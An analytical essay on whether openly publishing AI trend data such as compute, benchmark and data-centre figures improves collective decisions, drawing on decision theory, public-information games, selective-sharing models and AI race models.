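# Does publishing AI trend data openly improve collective decisions about AI, and under what conditions?

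## The argument for open AI data and what it assumes

AI trend data are repeated measurements of how artificial intelligence changes over time, such as how much computing power developers use, how models score on tests, what AI costs and earns, and how large its data centres are. Research groups and AI companies collect these figures and put many of them online. Most say they do so because governments, firms and the public will handle AI better if they know how fast it is changing. Critics reply that the numbers can mislead, that people quote whichever ones suit them, and that clear evidence of progress may push developers to race. The argument for publication depends on many assumptions.

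### The data and their publishers

Much of the data comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research organisation. According to its *Making sense of AI*, it began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who gathered facts on hundreds of machine-learning models. Early on, they studied training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard with figures to November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models (the most advanced at any given time) has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Our World in Data charts Epoch's database for general readers. Its highest estimate of training compute for a single model is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

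Most data on AI capability come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score models to compare them. A capability index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. The highest score on Epoch AI's index has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. Models that do not reason this way gained 6 points a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the record in November 2026 was 174, held by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

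Training a frontier model costs about 3.5 times more each year. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarised an Epoch analysis which found that the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen about 47% a quarter over three years, or around thirteenfold a year. Epoch AI also estimates the power, computing capacity and cost of 99 AI data centres from satellite images, permits and knowledge of how such sites are built. Together they have 15.7 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment, of which the largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, accounts for 1.246 gigawatts. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that the 86 sites it then covered accounted for 44% of the world's AI compute.

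Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI has also published the *AI Index*, a compilation of AI data, roughly every year since 2017. Its stated audience is policymakers, researchers, journalists, executives and the general public. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, averages nine tests into an index that gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category. METR, an independent evaluator, publishes time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the researchers time human experts on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and run the model on the same tasks. They then fit a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and find the time at which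 that chance is 50%. AI companies also publish data, mainly about their own models and how people use them.

### Sevilla's argument

Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, summed up the case for this work on 5 June 2025 in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025). He wrote that if everyone collectively knows more about AI, "we will make better decisions on average". A year earlier he had told Henshall (2024), in *The Epoch AI Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI*, that he wanted to do for AI what the economist William Nordhaus did for climate change, which was to lay the basis for rigorous study and evidence-based action. Anthropic, which builds frontier models, similarly says that its institute for studying AI's effects will publish findings so that governments, outside organisations and the public can make better decisions about AI development.

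The argument assumes that developers know things about AI that others don't, because otherwise publication would change nothing. Sevilla describes Epoch AI's view that, by default, most information about AI stays with a few people who work closely on the technology, while everyone else, from policymakers to researchers outside the companies, gets a "limited and delayed view".

Much of the important data about AI is missing or private. Our World in Data notes that about half of the 1,102 models Epoch classes as notable have no figure, and that many of the gaps belong to the newest leading models. Stanford HAI says data transparency in the field is declining. Anthropic concedes that a handful of labs hold the data on how people use AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence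 from inside the companies. Some of that evidence does come out, but detailed accounts seem to be rare. When OpenAI described in September 2026 how much of its own research it had automated, Fortune (2026) called the picture unusually granular.

Still, the urgency of publication rests on the claim that insiders know something that would change an outsider's mind, which is a stronger claim than that they know more. Jean-Stanislas Denain, who leads Epoch's insights team, doubts the stronger claim, at least for now. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026), he said he did not think staff at OpenAI or Anthropic were seeing something specific, hidden from the public, that warranted far more alarm. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.) He did not claim to know, and he pointed out that internal teams could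 be watching measures that outsiders lack, such as the efficiency gains a pre-training team gets from each new method. A jump in those gains could be an early warning, but satellites would not detect it. Outside measurement therefore narrows the gap between insiders and the public only for things that leave a visible trace, and publishing data on anything else depends on the companies' consent.

Epoch AI presents its role in this as neutral. Its staff disagree about whether advancing AI will benefit society, and it takes no position as an organisation. It will continue projects that speed up or slow down AI as long as their main purpose is public understanding, and it has worked for AI companies, including OpenAI, on those terms. It makes no official policy recommendations, but it will point out a policy's consequences. Sevilla's example is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute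 above which a law places duties on a model's developer. Epoch might estimate how many developers a given threshold would cover and add that lawmakers who want to keep that number small will have to raise the threshold, but it would not say whether they should.

### Five links

Between a published number and a better outcome lie several steps, and Sevilla's sentence passes over most of them. Written out, the argument requires at least the following:

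1. The data are accurate.
2. The data reach the people who decide, and those people understand them.
3. Their beliefs about AI become more accurate as a result.
4. They decide differently because of what they now believe.
5. The decisions, taken together, lead to better outcomes.

Any of these can hold while the next one fails, and no single kind of evidence tests them all.

Accuracy is the easiest to check, because a second party can repeat the measurement. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, treats satellite images as independent verification of data centres, because permits and company statements are not enough by themselves. The study draws on Epoch's own data-centre project, to which its author contributed, so it is a better test of the method than of Epoch's accuracy. Epoch has also begun to audit benchmarks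 in response to doubts about whether they are sound. Revisions to published estimates are informative as well. When METR (2026) re-estimated its trend in January 2026 with a larger set of tasks, the doubling time over the whole period hardly changed, at about 196 days. For models since 2023, it fell from 165 days to 131, which raises the implied growth in time horizons from about 4.6-fold a year to about 6.9-fold. The older estimate had a range of 129 to 211 days, which includes the newer one, so readers who had noted the range would have had less to correct than those who remembered only the headline number.

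Surveys and citations can show whether data reach the right people, and comprehension tests can show whether those people understand them. Publishers can do some of this themselves. Epoch AI (2025), for instance, surveyed its own impact, but such a survey mainly reaches people who already follow the organisation and reveals little about officials who have never heard of it. Understanding is the harder part. METR spends much of its page correcting misreadings. A two-hour time horizon does not mean that the AI can work alone for two hours, and an eight-hour one does not mean that it can automate an eight-hour job. The tasks are tidier than real work, and the human completion times come from capable people who are new to the project. A minister could see the chart and still come away with one of these misreadings.

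Researchers can test how information affects beliefs by showing some facts to a randomly chosen group and comparing its answers with those of a group that did not see them. This shows whether beliefs change, but when the beliefs are about the future, researchers have to wait and score the forecasts to learn whether they became more accurate. When Epoch AI posted Sevilla's essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, one commenter objected to optimism that information will improve beliefs, because people once expected the internet to bring an age of enlightenment and it did not. The analogy is loose, since the internet carried falsehoods as freely as facts, but it does count against the idea that access is enough.

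Changing a budget or a law is harder than changing one's mind in a survey, so testing whether beliefs affect decisions takes experiments that follow what people do, or records that show which figures a body had when it chose. Data that do change decisions may not push them all the same way. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Epoch AI, left to start Apollo Research, which works on AI safety. Tamay Besiroglu, another co-founder, left with three colleagues to start Mechanize, which makes data for automating work. Epoch AI says its former staff's ventures rest on very different beliefs about what should be done about AI, though these people had presumably seen much the same charts. Another comment under the LessWrong version of Epoch AI's essay said that three staff members had recently made what the commenter considered an incredibly bad decision, despite being far better informed than most people.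 This is weak evidence, because it concerns only three people and relies on the commenter's own judgment of their decision, but it identifies the right difficulty, which is that what people do with a fact depends on what they want.

Outcomes are the hardest of all to test, because nobody can publish AI data in half the world and withhold them in the other half. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence. They can use formal models to work out what follows when many people, or a few rivals, act on the same information. They can also study what happened in other fields when an authority made hospitals, companies or governments publish figures they had kept private.

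Publication can fail to improve decisions in several ways, some worse than others. If the data never reach decision-makers, or reach them and change nothing, publication only wastes effort. If the data are wrong or misread, people may end up with less accurate beliefs than before. Publication can also do harm by successfully informing people, because even if each person responds sensibly to the data, their combined actions may lead to an outcome none of them wanted.

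### Better for whom

"Better decisions" can mean at least two things. A decision may better serve the aims of whoever makes it, or it may be better for everyone. Often it does both. An electricity company with a sound estimate of AI's power demand can build the right amount of capacity, which benefits both the company and its customers. The two conflict when one party's gain is another's loss. A developer that learns it is behind may serve its own aims by cutting its safety testing short, but this may leave the rest of the world worse off.

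If "improve" means serving each decision-maker's own aims better, the claim that open data improves decisions is close to a truism for someone acting alone. Accurate information that takes no money or effort to get, and that can be ignored, cannot lower the result a careful reasoner expects. The same does not follow for people whose choices affect one another. Their case is the one that matters for public policy, so the claim needs proof there.

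Epoch AI does not say which meaning of "better" it intends. Because it takes no view on whether AI should go faster, it cannot reasonably count a decision to speed up or slow down as an improvement. Sevilla says that he will not agree with every decision his work informs, which suggests that he means decisions that better serve the decision-makers' own aims, or decisions that are better on balance. Elsewhere, Epoch AI refers only to decisions informed by the best available data. If a decision counts as better simply because it rests on better evidence, then publishing evidence improves decisions almost by definition, but this does not imply that the results will be better.

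Saying that open data improves decisions "on average" allows for some decisions getting worse, which makes the claim much easier to defend, but its meaning depends on how the decisions are weighted. Suppose a published figure helps ninety-nine deciders by one unit each and leads one large developer to a choice that harms everyone else by 200 units in total. Ninety-nine of the hundred decisions have improved, but the net effect is a loss of 101 units. This is a realistic concern with AI because a few companies and governments make the choices with the largest effects. An average that counts every decision equally could rise while the most important decisions get worse. The sensible version of the claim weights decisions by their stakes, and it is much less obvious than the unweighted version.

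### Compared with what

Published data usually look better than ignorance, but people who lack data still form opinions, so the alternative may be speculation. Henshall asks readers to imagine a response to climate change that relied on the speculation of pundits and chief executives, and suggests that the AI debate was more or less in that state. If so, even rough measurements might help.

The other alternative is that somebody collects the same data and keeps them private. Comparing publication with this alternative isolates the value of publishing, whereas comparing it with having no data also includes the value of collecting them. The two comparisons can give opposite answers, because a measurement worth collecting might do more good if only a regulator sees it. It might also be useless to a regulator who cannot cite it in public. For the British research agency ARIA, Epoch AI delivered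 a short private report on compute trends but released the data it had gathered along the way. Other arrangements fall between publication and secrecy. Anthropic let three outside research institutions design and run their own studies on its usage data, through a tool that protects users' privacy, without releasing the data to the public.

The right comparison also depends on the reader. A leading developer may already know the published figure or have a better one, so it learns little from publication. A member of parliament may well have no figure otherwise. Publication also lets each reader know that the others have seen the figure, which private briefings cannot do even if they all contain the same number.

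### Three objections

Accurate data can still mislead. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest models fall in that range. METR also warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models, because it has limited capacity and skips some releases. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) argues that benchmarks may distort progress per dollar, because much of the gain in scores came from models that cost more to run. The paper corrects for this using data from Epoch and Artificial Analysis, which supports the case for openness, since outsiders could make the correction only because both organisations had published their data.

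A second worry is that people can cite accurate figures selectively. Someone could cite the 3.5-fold annual rise in training costs to argue that AI is growing ruinously expensive, or the thirteenfold annual fall in the price of a given level of performance to argue that it will soon be nearly free. Both figures may be correct, but someone who hears only one will be less well informed than someone who sees the whole dataset. Selection can also happen before publication. Anthropic admits that the data labs release often answers the labs' own questions rather than those of outside researchers.

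The remaining objection is that data help the wrong actors. A funder who made Epoch a small grant through the platform Manifund discussed this risk publicly. The funder wrote that good information might lead more people to see that AI is important and join the race, and might intensify competition by showing laggards that they are behind. But the funder guessed that belief in AI's importance is already widespread, that the top labs know more than Epoch can tell them, and that a leader who can see its lead is less likely to panic. The funder's example was the Cold War "missile gap", when American fears of falling behind the Soviet Union proved mistaken. The funder claimed no expertise, and the guess about the labs only partly answers the objection. If the labs learn little from published data, the data mostly affect outsiders, including investors and governments that can fund a race as well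 as restrain it.

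## Theory: when public information improves a group's judgement

### One reader

Suppose a government must decide whether to prepare for fast progress in AI, which it gives a probability of 0.5. Preparing means a loss of 4 units whatever happens, and being unprepared for fast progress means a loss of 10. Without data, the expected loss from not preparing is 5, so the government prepares and loses 4.

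Now suppose the government also sees a free signal, such as a published trend, that is right 80% of the time whether progress is fast or slow. Half the time, the signal points to fast progress. The probability of fast progress then rises to 0.8 and waiting would cost 8 on average, so the government prepares, at a cost of 4. The other half of the time, the signal points to slow progress. The probability of fast progress then falls to 0.2, and the government waits, at an average cost of 2. Its expected cost is therefore 3 instead of 4, so the signal is worth 1 unit.

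The result is general. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the short proof that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Someone who looks at the evidence before acting can pick the best act for each thing they might see, while someone who doesn't look has to pick one act for all cases. Looking therefore cannot lower expected utility, because a person who has looked can still choose the act they would have chosen blind. It raises expected utility unless a single act is best whatever the evidence turns out to be. In symbols, let f(j, k) be the utility expected from act j if observation k occurs, multiplied by the probability of k. Then

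Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

The left side is the value of looking first and the right side is the value of acting blind.

The statistician David Blackwell studied the related question of when one source of evidence is better than another for everybody. His *Comparison of Experiments* started from a definition by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, under which one experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, people can achieve with it any result they could achieve with the other. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, Blackwell (1953) proved that this holds exactly when people can, in effect, imitate the poorer experiment by adding random noise to the better one. Any data are therefore at least as good as none, since anyone can turn data into pure noise.

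Many pairs of signals, however, can't be ranked this way. Suppose two signals are each right 80% of the time. The first always detects fast progress but gives a false alarm in 40% of slow cases. The second misses 40% of fast cases but gives no false alarms. For the government above, the first signal is better because it lowers the expected cost to 2.8, compared with 3.2 for the second. For a government whose preparations cost 7, the second is better. Its expected cost is 5 without data, 4.9 with the first signal and 4.1 with the second. Two ministries could therefore reasonably disagree about which of two equally accurate benchmarks to follow.

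These results assume that readers know how accurate the signal is. If the government believes the signal is 80% accurate but its true accuracy is q, the expected cost is 7 − 5q. At q = 0.6 this equals 4, the cost of having no data, so below 60% accuracy the government would do better to ignore the signal. If the signal is no better than a coin toss, the expected cost is 4.5. Trusting the signal too little does less harm. A government that believes an 80% accurate signal is only 55% accurate will prepare whatever the signal shows, at a cost of 4. It misses a saving but is no worse off than it would be without the data.

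Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician who anticipated Good's argument in 1931, distinguished these two situations. Torsell reconstructs two arguments from her paper. The first relies on the assumption that a bettor's probabilities match the actual frequencies of events, and shows that the bettor will in fact gain at least as much with more evidence as without it. The second drops that assumption and shows only that the bettor will expect to gain at least as much. People who publish AI data to improve decisions need the first, stronger conclusion, so they have to care whether readers know how far to trust the numbers. By this reasoning, METR's list of common misreadings helps make its time horizons useful.

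Good's theorem also has limits that better labelling cannot remove. It assumes that getting and reading the evidence takes no money or effort, and that looking at the evidence does not change what the reader is trying to predict. It also does not cover a reader whose competitors react to what the reader has learned.

### Readers who watch one another

People's decisions about AI usually depend on what they expect others to do. An investor, for example, wants to be right about the technology but also to hold shares that other investors will soon want. In *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris and Shin (2002) modelled people with both aims and showed that better public information can leave them worse off.

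In the model, a very large number of people each choose a number, aᵢ, and want it to be close to an unknown truth, θ. They also compete to be close to one another's choices. The weight on matching others is r, which lies between 0 and 1, and the weight on being right is 1 − r. The matching contest is zero-sum, so the group's welfare depends only on how far people's choices are from the truth.

Everyone sees a public signal, y, and knows that the others see it. Each person also has a private signal, xᵢ, that nobody else sees. Each signal equals the truth plus its own random error. A signal's precision is one divided by the variance of its error. We write α for the precision of the public signal and β for that of each private signal.

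Someone who cared only about the truth would weight the two signals by their precision. Someone who also wants to match others has to guess what they will choose, and the public signal is a better guide to that because the others have seen it too. Suppose the signals are equally precise. A person's estimate of the truth then puts a weight of 1/2 on the private signal. Their estimate of what other people estimate puts only 1/4 on it, and their estimate of what others think that others estimate puts 1/8 on it. The more rounds of second-guessing, the closer the answer gets to the public signal alone. The model has a single equilibrium, in which each person chooses

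aᵢ = (αy + β(1 − r)xᵢ) / (α + β(1 − r)).

The factor 1 − r shrinks the weight on the private signal below what its precision deserves. Each person's expected squared error is then

(α + β(1 − r)²) / (α + β(1 − r))².

With r = 0.75 and β = 1, the formula gives these values:

| Public precision α | Weight people put on the public signal | Weight that would minimise error | Expected squared error | Lowest achievable error |
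|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no public signal) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.125 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

A weak public signal raises the group's error by a third. At half the precision of the private signals, it leaves the error unchanged, and at equal precision it reduces the error substantially, though by less than it could. Each person already knows exactly how noisy the public signal is and responds sensibly, so warnings about error margins would not fix the problem.

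The harm occurs only under certain conditions. A more precise public signal always helps if people have no private information or if r is one half or less. More precise private information always helps. The size of r among people who make decisions about AI is an open question, but it is probably larger for investors than for ministries.

Public information looks less helpful if the group's average judgement matters more than each person's accuracy, as it might when many separate choices determine total investment. Independent private errors cancel out in an average, but an error in the public signal remains because everyone shares it. In the last row of the table, each person's error has fallen by about a third, but the squared error of the average judgement is 0.64, compared with close to zero without a public signal. Morris and Shin call their version of this example rather simplistic,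 since real private opinions draw on shared material and their errors would not cancel so completely. That is surely true of opinions about AI, many of which come from the same few announcements.

### How good the public signal has to be

Commentators read the model as an argument against openness, particularly at central banks. Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted the mathematics but asked how often the harmful case would arise. More public precision raises the error only if α/β is less than (2r − 1)(1 − r). That expression is at most 1/8, which it reaches at r = 0.75, so the variance of the public signal's error must be more than eight times that of a typical private signal before a small improvement in the public signal does harm. At r = 5/8 or 7/8, it must be almost eleven times as large.

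Publishing something is better than publishing nothing only if α > β(2r − 1), which is a stricter condition. Since r is below 1, a public signal as precise as the private ones always meets it. Svensson thought central banks would meet it easily, because they spend far more on studying the economy than any private firm does. He added that having no public information is not a realistic alternative, since some always exists.

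Morris, Shin and Tong accepted the comment's conclusions in their reply, *Social Value of Public Information*. They pointed out that a public signal can still need to be quite precise to be worth publishing when r is close to 1 (at r = 0.95, it needs 90% of the precision of a private one), and that whether a given signal is precise enough is an empirical question.

For AI, whether published data help must depend on the reader. A published figure is easily good enough to help a member of parliament who has no other data, but it may not be good enough to help a developer with better data of its own. If published data do harm in the way Morris and Shin describe, the harm will probably occur among well-informed people who set aside what they know in favour of a crude figure that everyone else is quoting.

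Morris and colleagues also pointed out that public and private information may share the same error, which more precision does not fix. In their example, two people hold private signals that contain a common error as well as errors of their own. A central bank can publish a report from an independent source alone, or combine that source with another that contains the common error. The combined report is more precise, but if the two sources are equally precise and r is 0.5, each person's expected squared error is about 0.39 with the combined report and 0.35 with the independent report, because the combined report repeats an error they already have. Svensson replied that a bank would more plausibly average many private signals, which makes the source with the common error more precise, and that publishing the combined report then helps.

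AI data based on company announcements repeats any errors in them, and readers who follow those announcements pick up the same errors. Satellite images of data centres also lead to errors, but different ones. A somewhat noisier estimate from an independent source may therefore help readers more than a more precise one based on information they already have.

A government that holds data can also act on them directly. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, added this to the model and found that it considerably strengthens the original case against disclosure. The result applies to a regulator that can change the rules itself, but applies less to a research group such as Epoch AI, whose data can affect policy only if other people see them.

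So far, private information has been fixed, but people who can read a free public figure may stop paying for their own research. *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information* (Ui, 2022) lets people buy private precision and assumes the policymaker knows only that each extra unit costs them at least as much as the one before. A cautious policymaker might then judge each level of public precision by the lowest welfare it could lead to under any such cost. By this test, more precise public information always helps in the Morris and Shin game. The worst case is when every unit costs the same. A better public signal then displaces private research most strongly, and the money people save outweighs any harm from their overreaction.

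This is a weaker endorsement than it sounds, because part of the benefit comes from spending less on research rather than from better judgement. Suppose that doubling the precision of private information doubles the cost of adding another unit of precision. In Ui's results, welfare net of research costs then always rises with public precision as long as r is below 0.75. If the savings on research are left out, welfare can fall once r exceeds 0.25. Between those values, people may be better off on balance even though their judgements have become less accurate. That is fine if they alone bear the consequences of their mistakes, but people who cut their own research on AI may be making decisions that mostly affect others.

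The effect of public information also depends on how people acquire their own. *Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition* (Ui, 2022) models people who can choose freely what to learn, but whose payoff falls in proportion to the uncertainty they remove. When they want to match one another, more public information leaves them with less information in total, because they cut private learning by more than the public signal adds. Public information therefore starts to do harm at a lower r than it does when private information is fixed. Even so, it is never best to publish nothing.

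All these versions treat everyone alike. Murayama (2026), in *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information*, instead lets each person care about matching particular others, and counts a failure to match as a loss to the group. The second change alone removes much of the worry that public information does harm. When everyone cares equally about matching, public information always helps in Murayama's model, and it helps more when the wish to match is stronger. In Morris and Shin's version, people compete to match one another and society gains nothing from it. That fits traders guessing one another's trades, but not governments that want compatible safety standards and are better off if they align.

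The harm returns when many people want to match a small group whose members care mostly about matching each other. In the simplest case, Bob and Carol care a great deal about matching each other, Ann cares a little about matching Bob, and nobody tries to match Ann. Suppose the public signal supplies only 5% of each person's combined precision, so that someone who cared only about the truth would give it a weight of 0.05. If Bob and Carol put a weight of 0.95 on matching each other, each gives the public signal a weight of about 0.51. Ann puts a weight of only 0.2 on matching Bob, yet she gives the signal about 0.15. Because the signal has moved Bob away from the truth, Ann must either follow him or fail to match him, and she would be better off without the signal. If enough people are in Ann's position, the signal makes the group as a whole worse off.

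AI looks something like this, with a few companies and investors watching each other closely and a great many firms and governments following their lead. But Ann can lose only if private signals supply at least 81% of the combined precision, and Murayama's model assumes that everyone's private signals are equally good, whereas in AI the core knows much more than its followers. The model probably overstates the danger for AI, because followers who know little have more to gain from a published figure and a core with good internal data has less reason to rely on it.

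### The same data, different conclusions

People in the models above agree about what a signal means, even if they disagree about what to do. Under that assumption, a standard result in statistics implies that enough shared, informative data should bring them to the same view even if they start with different opinions, as long as none of those opinions rules out the truth.

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, showed that what people can learn from evidence depends heavily on knowing exactly how it relates to the truth. As an invented example, suppose that on a sound benchmark, 80% of new models set a record if progress is fast and 20% do if it is slow. Suppose also that developers may have trained their models on the test questions, in which case 80% set a record whether progress is fast or slow. If a very long run of results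 shows a rate of 80%, everybody can rule out slow progress on a sound benchmark, but they cannot distinguish fast progress from slow progress on a compromised one.

Two readers might see the same high benchmark score, which could reflect either fast progress or a compromised test. The first began with a probability of 0.5 for fast progress and 0.1 for a compromised test, and now puts fast progress at 0.91. The second began with 0.2 for fast progress and 0.5 for a compromised test, and now puts fast progress at 0.33. Both were right to raise their estimates of fast progress, but the gap between them grew from 30 percentage points to 58. More scores from the same benchmark would not close it.

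In this case the readers had serious doubts about the test. The main theorem of Acemoglu and colleagues shows, more surprisingly, that very slight doubt can be enough. However close two people are to certainty about what the signals mean, their remaining doubt can take a form that leaves both almost sure they will still disagree substantially after seeing unlimited shared evidence. Each is almost sure that they will learn the truth and the other person will not.

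The paper illustrates this with inspectors looking for a secret weapons programme. If they find radioactive residue at three sites in a country, they may conclude that the country has such a programme. If they find residue everywhere they look, they will start to suspect their instruments. When evidence is too strong for the accepted explanation, people start to question that explanation, and they may do so at different points.

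The theorem shows only that lasting disagreement is possible. Whether it arises depends on how quickly the probability people give to surprising signal rates falls off. Agreement survives a little doubt if that probability falls very quickly, as it does in the tails of a normal distribution, but can fail if it falls slowly. Acemoglu and colleagues also found that when doubts are small, beliefs come very close together for long periods before they drift apart. Since nobody will see an infinite series of AI data, those periods may be what matters in practice.

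People who disagree in this way still come to agree about the frequency of future signals. Two readers of the same benchmark could make identical forecasts of next year's scores and still disagree about whether those scores mean that AI can replace office workers. Testing whether shared data make people's forecasts of the data converge would not detect this disagreement, and more data from the same series would not resolve it. Evidence about what the series measures might resolve it, which is a reason to value Epoch AI's benchmark audits or a comparison of test scores with the results of real work.

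### Genuine results, selected

Readers in these models see all the public data, but most officials see only what somebody passes on to them. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models how an advocate who chooses what to pass on can influence officials without fabricating anything. Its historical case is the American tobacco industry, whose research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet in 1954 that emphasised research favourable to smoking.

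The scientists in the model choose between two actions. Action A succeeds half the time, and everyone knows it. Action B succeeds slightly more often, but nobody knows whether it is slightly better or worse than A. In each round, scientists who favour B try it several times and share the results with the colleagues they are linked to. The scientists then update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Policymakers run no tests. They start out sceptical of B, listen to some of the scientists, and update by the same rule. An advocate for A sees every result and sends all the policymakers only the results in which B did badly.

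Weatherall and colleagues found that in many of their simulations with the advocate, the scientists came to believe the truth while the policymakers became almost certain of the falsehood. Without the advocate, the policymakers lagged only slightly behind the scientists. Policymakers who listened to more scientists were harder to mislead. The comparison covers only the runs in which the scientists reached the right answer, so it measures how far the advocate can move policymakers' beliefs away from the scientists', but not how often this happens in the world.

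An advocate can mislead people by selecting from honest studies, especially when the studies are small. Suppose B succeeds 60% of the time, people are unsure whether its success rate is 60% or 40%, and each study makes ten trials. About one study in six will record four successes or fewer by chance. A hundred such studies together would leave no reasonable doubt that B is better, but around seventeen of them would favour the 40% rate. Someone who sees only those seventeen and treats them as a fair sample will turn sharply against B. Even if each had exactly four successes, together they would cut the odds in favour of B by a factor of nearly a million, and any with fewer successes would cut the odds further. If each study made a hundred trials instead of ten, fewer than one in fifty would have a result the advocate could use.

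The policymakers handle each result correctly, but they do not account for how it reached them. They may even count one result twice if they hear it from both a scientist and the advocate. Like the government that over-trusted its signal, they are no longer guaranteed by Good's theorem that extra information won't make their decisions worse on average. A policymaker who knew the advocate's rule could correct for it, or at worst ignore everything the advocate sent.

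Weatherall and colleagues report that journalists who try to be fair to both sides of a scientific question can mislead people much as deliberate selective sharing does. They also found that selective sharing often misleads people more effectively than paying for new studies and burying the unwelcome ones, even though it interferes less with the research itself.

Publishing data can make selective reporting by advocates either easier or harder. Advocates can choose only from results they can see, so each new published series gives them more to choose from. But a complete public record also lets a policymaker or a rival advocate find what somebody left out. The model suggests that the balance depends on how much of the full record reaches decision-makers and how noisy the individual results are. An advocate can find more favourable results in a small benchmark with erratic scores than in a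 large, stable one. Putting a database online does not by itself solve the problem if ministers still see the data one chart at a time.

### Settling too early

Sharing everything with everyone can make a group's judgement worse. The philosopher Kevin Zollman used the same kind of model, without the advocate, to compare communities in which each scientist hears only from a couple of neighbours with communities in which everyone hears from everyone. The fully connected communities reached a consensus faster, but they were more likely to settle on the worse option.

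This can happen because scientists in the model learn about B only by trying it. If early trials of B happen to go badly and all the scientists see the results at once, they may all give up on B, and then no further evidence can arrive to correct them. In a sparsely connected community, the bad results spread slowly, so some scientists keep trying B and their better results have time to spread.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) reran the simulations over a much wider range of conditions and found the effect in only a small part of that range. It appears when the problem is hard, with few scientists, little data in each round and only a slight difference between the two options. Otherwise, the fully connected community is about as reliable as the sparse one, and quicker. These results don't refute the mechanism, but they remove most of the reason to restrict sharing as a general policy.

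Most AI trend data do not meet the mechanism's central condition. Data centres keep growing and new benchmark scores keep appearing whether or not a particular ministry believes in fast progress, so an early misjudgement about the trend does not prevent later evidence from correcting it. The danger is greater when a choice determines what evidence is produced, as when developers choose which methods to pursue. If an early public comparison makes one approach to AI safety look weak and every laboratory drops it, nobody will find out whether the comparison was a fluke. With a few well-funded groups, small tests and slight differences between methods, this case could fall within the narrow range of conditions where Zollman's effect still occurs.

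## Theory: when rivals learn about each other's progress

Good's theorem holds because a reader can always act as if they had not seen the data. It no longer applies to a developer with rivals, because the developer can ignore the data but cannot make its rivals act as they would have without it.

Suppose two laboratories each decide whether to test a new model carefully or rush it out. It is equally likely that one is far ahead of the other or that they are close. If one is far ahead, each laboratory gets 4 if it tests and 0 if it rushes, whatever the other does. If they are close, each gets 4 if both test and 2 if both rush, but if only one rushes, it gets 6 and the other gets 0.

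If neither laboratory knows the gap, testing is the better choice. If the rival tests, testing gives an average payoff of 4 and rushing gives 3. If the rival rushes, testing gives 2 and rushing gives 1. Both therefore test and get 4. Publishing the gap changes nothing if it is large, because both still test. If it is small, rushing gives a higher payoff whatever the other does, so both rush and get 2. Publication therefore lowers each laboratory's average payoff from 4 to 3.

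Each laboratory does better by reading the report, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if nobody had published it. A laboratory that ignores the report and always tests gets an average payoff of only 2 when its rival acts on the report.

### When the most capable team always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models this problem for AI. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

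A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large μ means teams differ widely in capability, so cutting corners gains them relatively little.

If every team knows every team's capability, the leader's safety level, s, depends on its lead, Δ. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the share of the value a team loses when its rival wins. The second team therefore has no reason to challenge if es is at most Δ, so the leader can choose a safety level of Δ/e. With e = 1, a lead of 0.5 allows half of full safety, and a lead of 0.1 allows a tenth.

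Teams that know only their own capability behave differently. The strong ones expect to win anyway and take precautions, while the weak ones gamble. Teams that know nothing, even about themselves, all choose the same safety level. The formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity e | Range of capability μ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
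|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the top row, the teams themselves do worse when they know more. Each team's expected payoff is 0.5 when neither knows any capabilities, 0.33 when each knows only its own, and 0.29 when each knows both.

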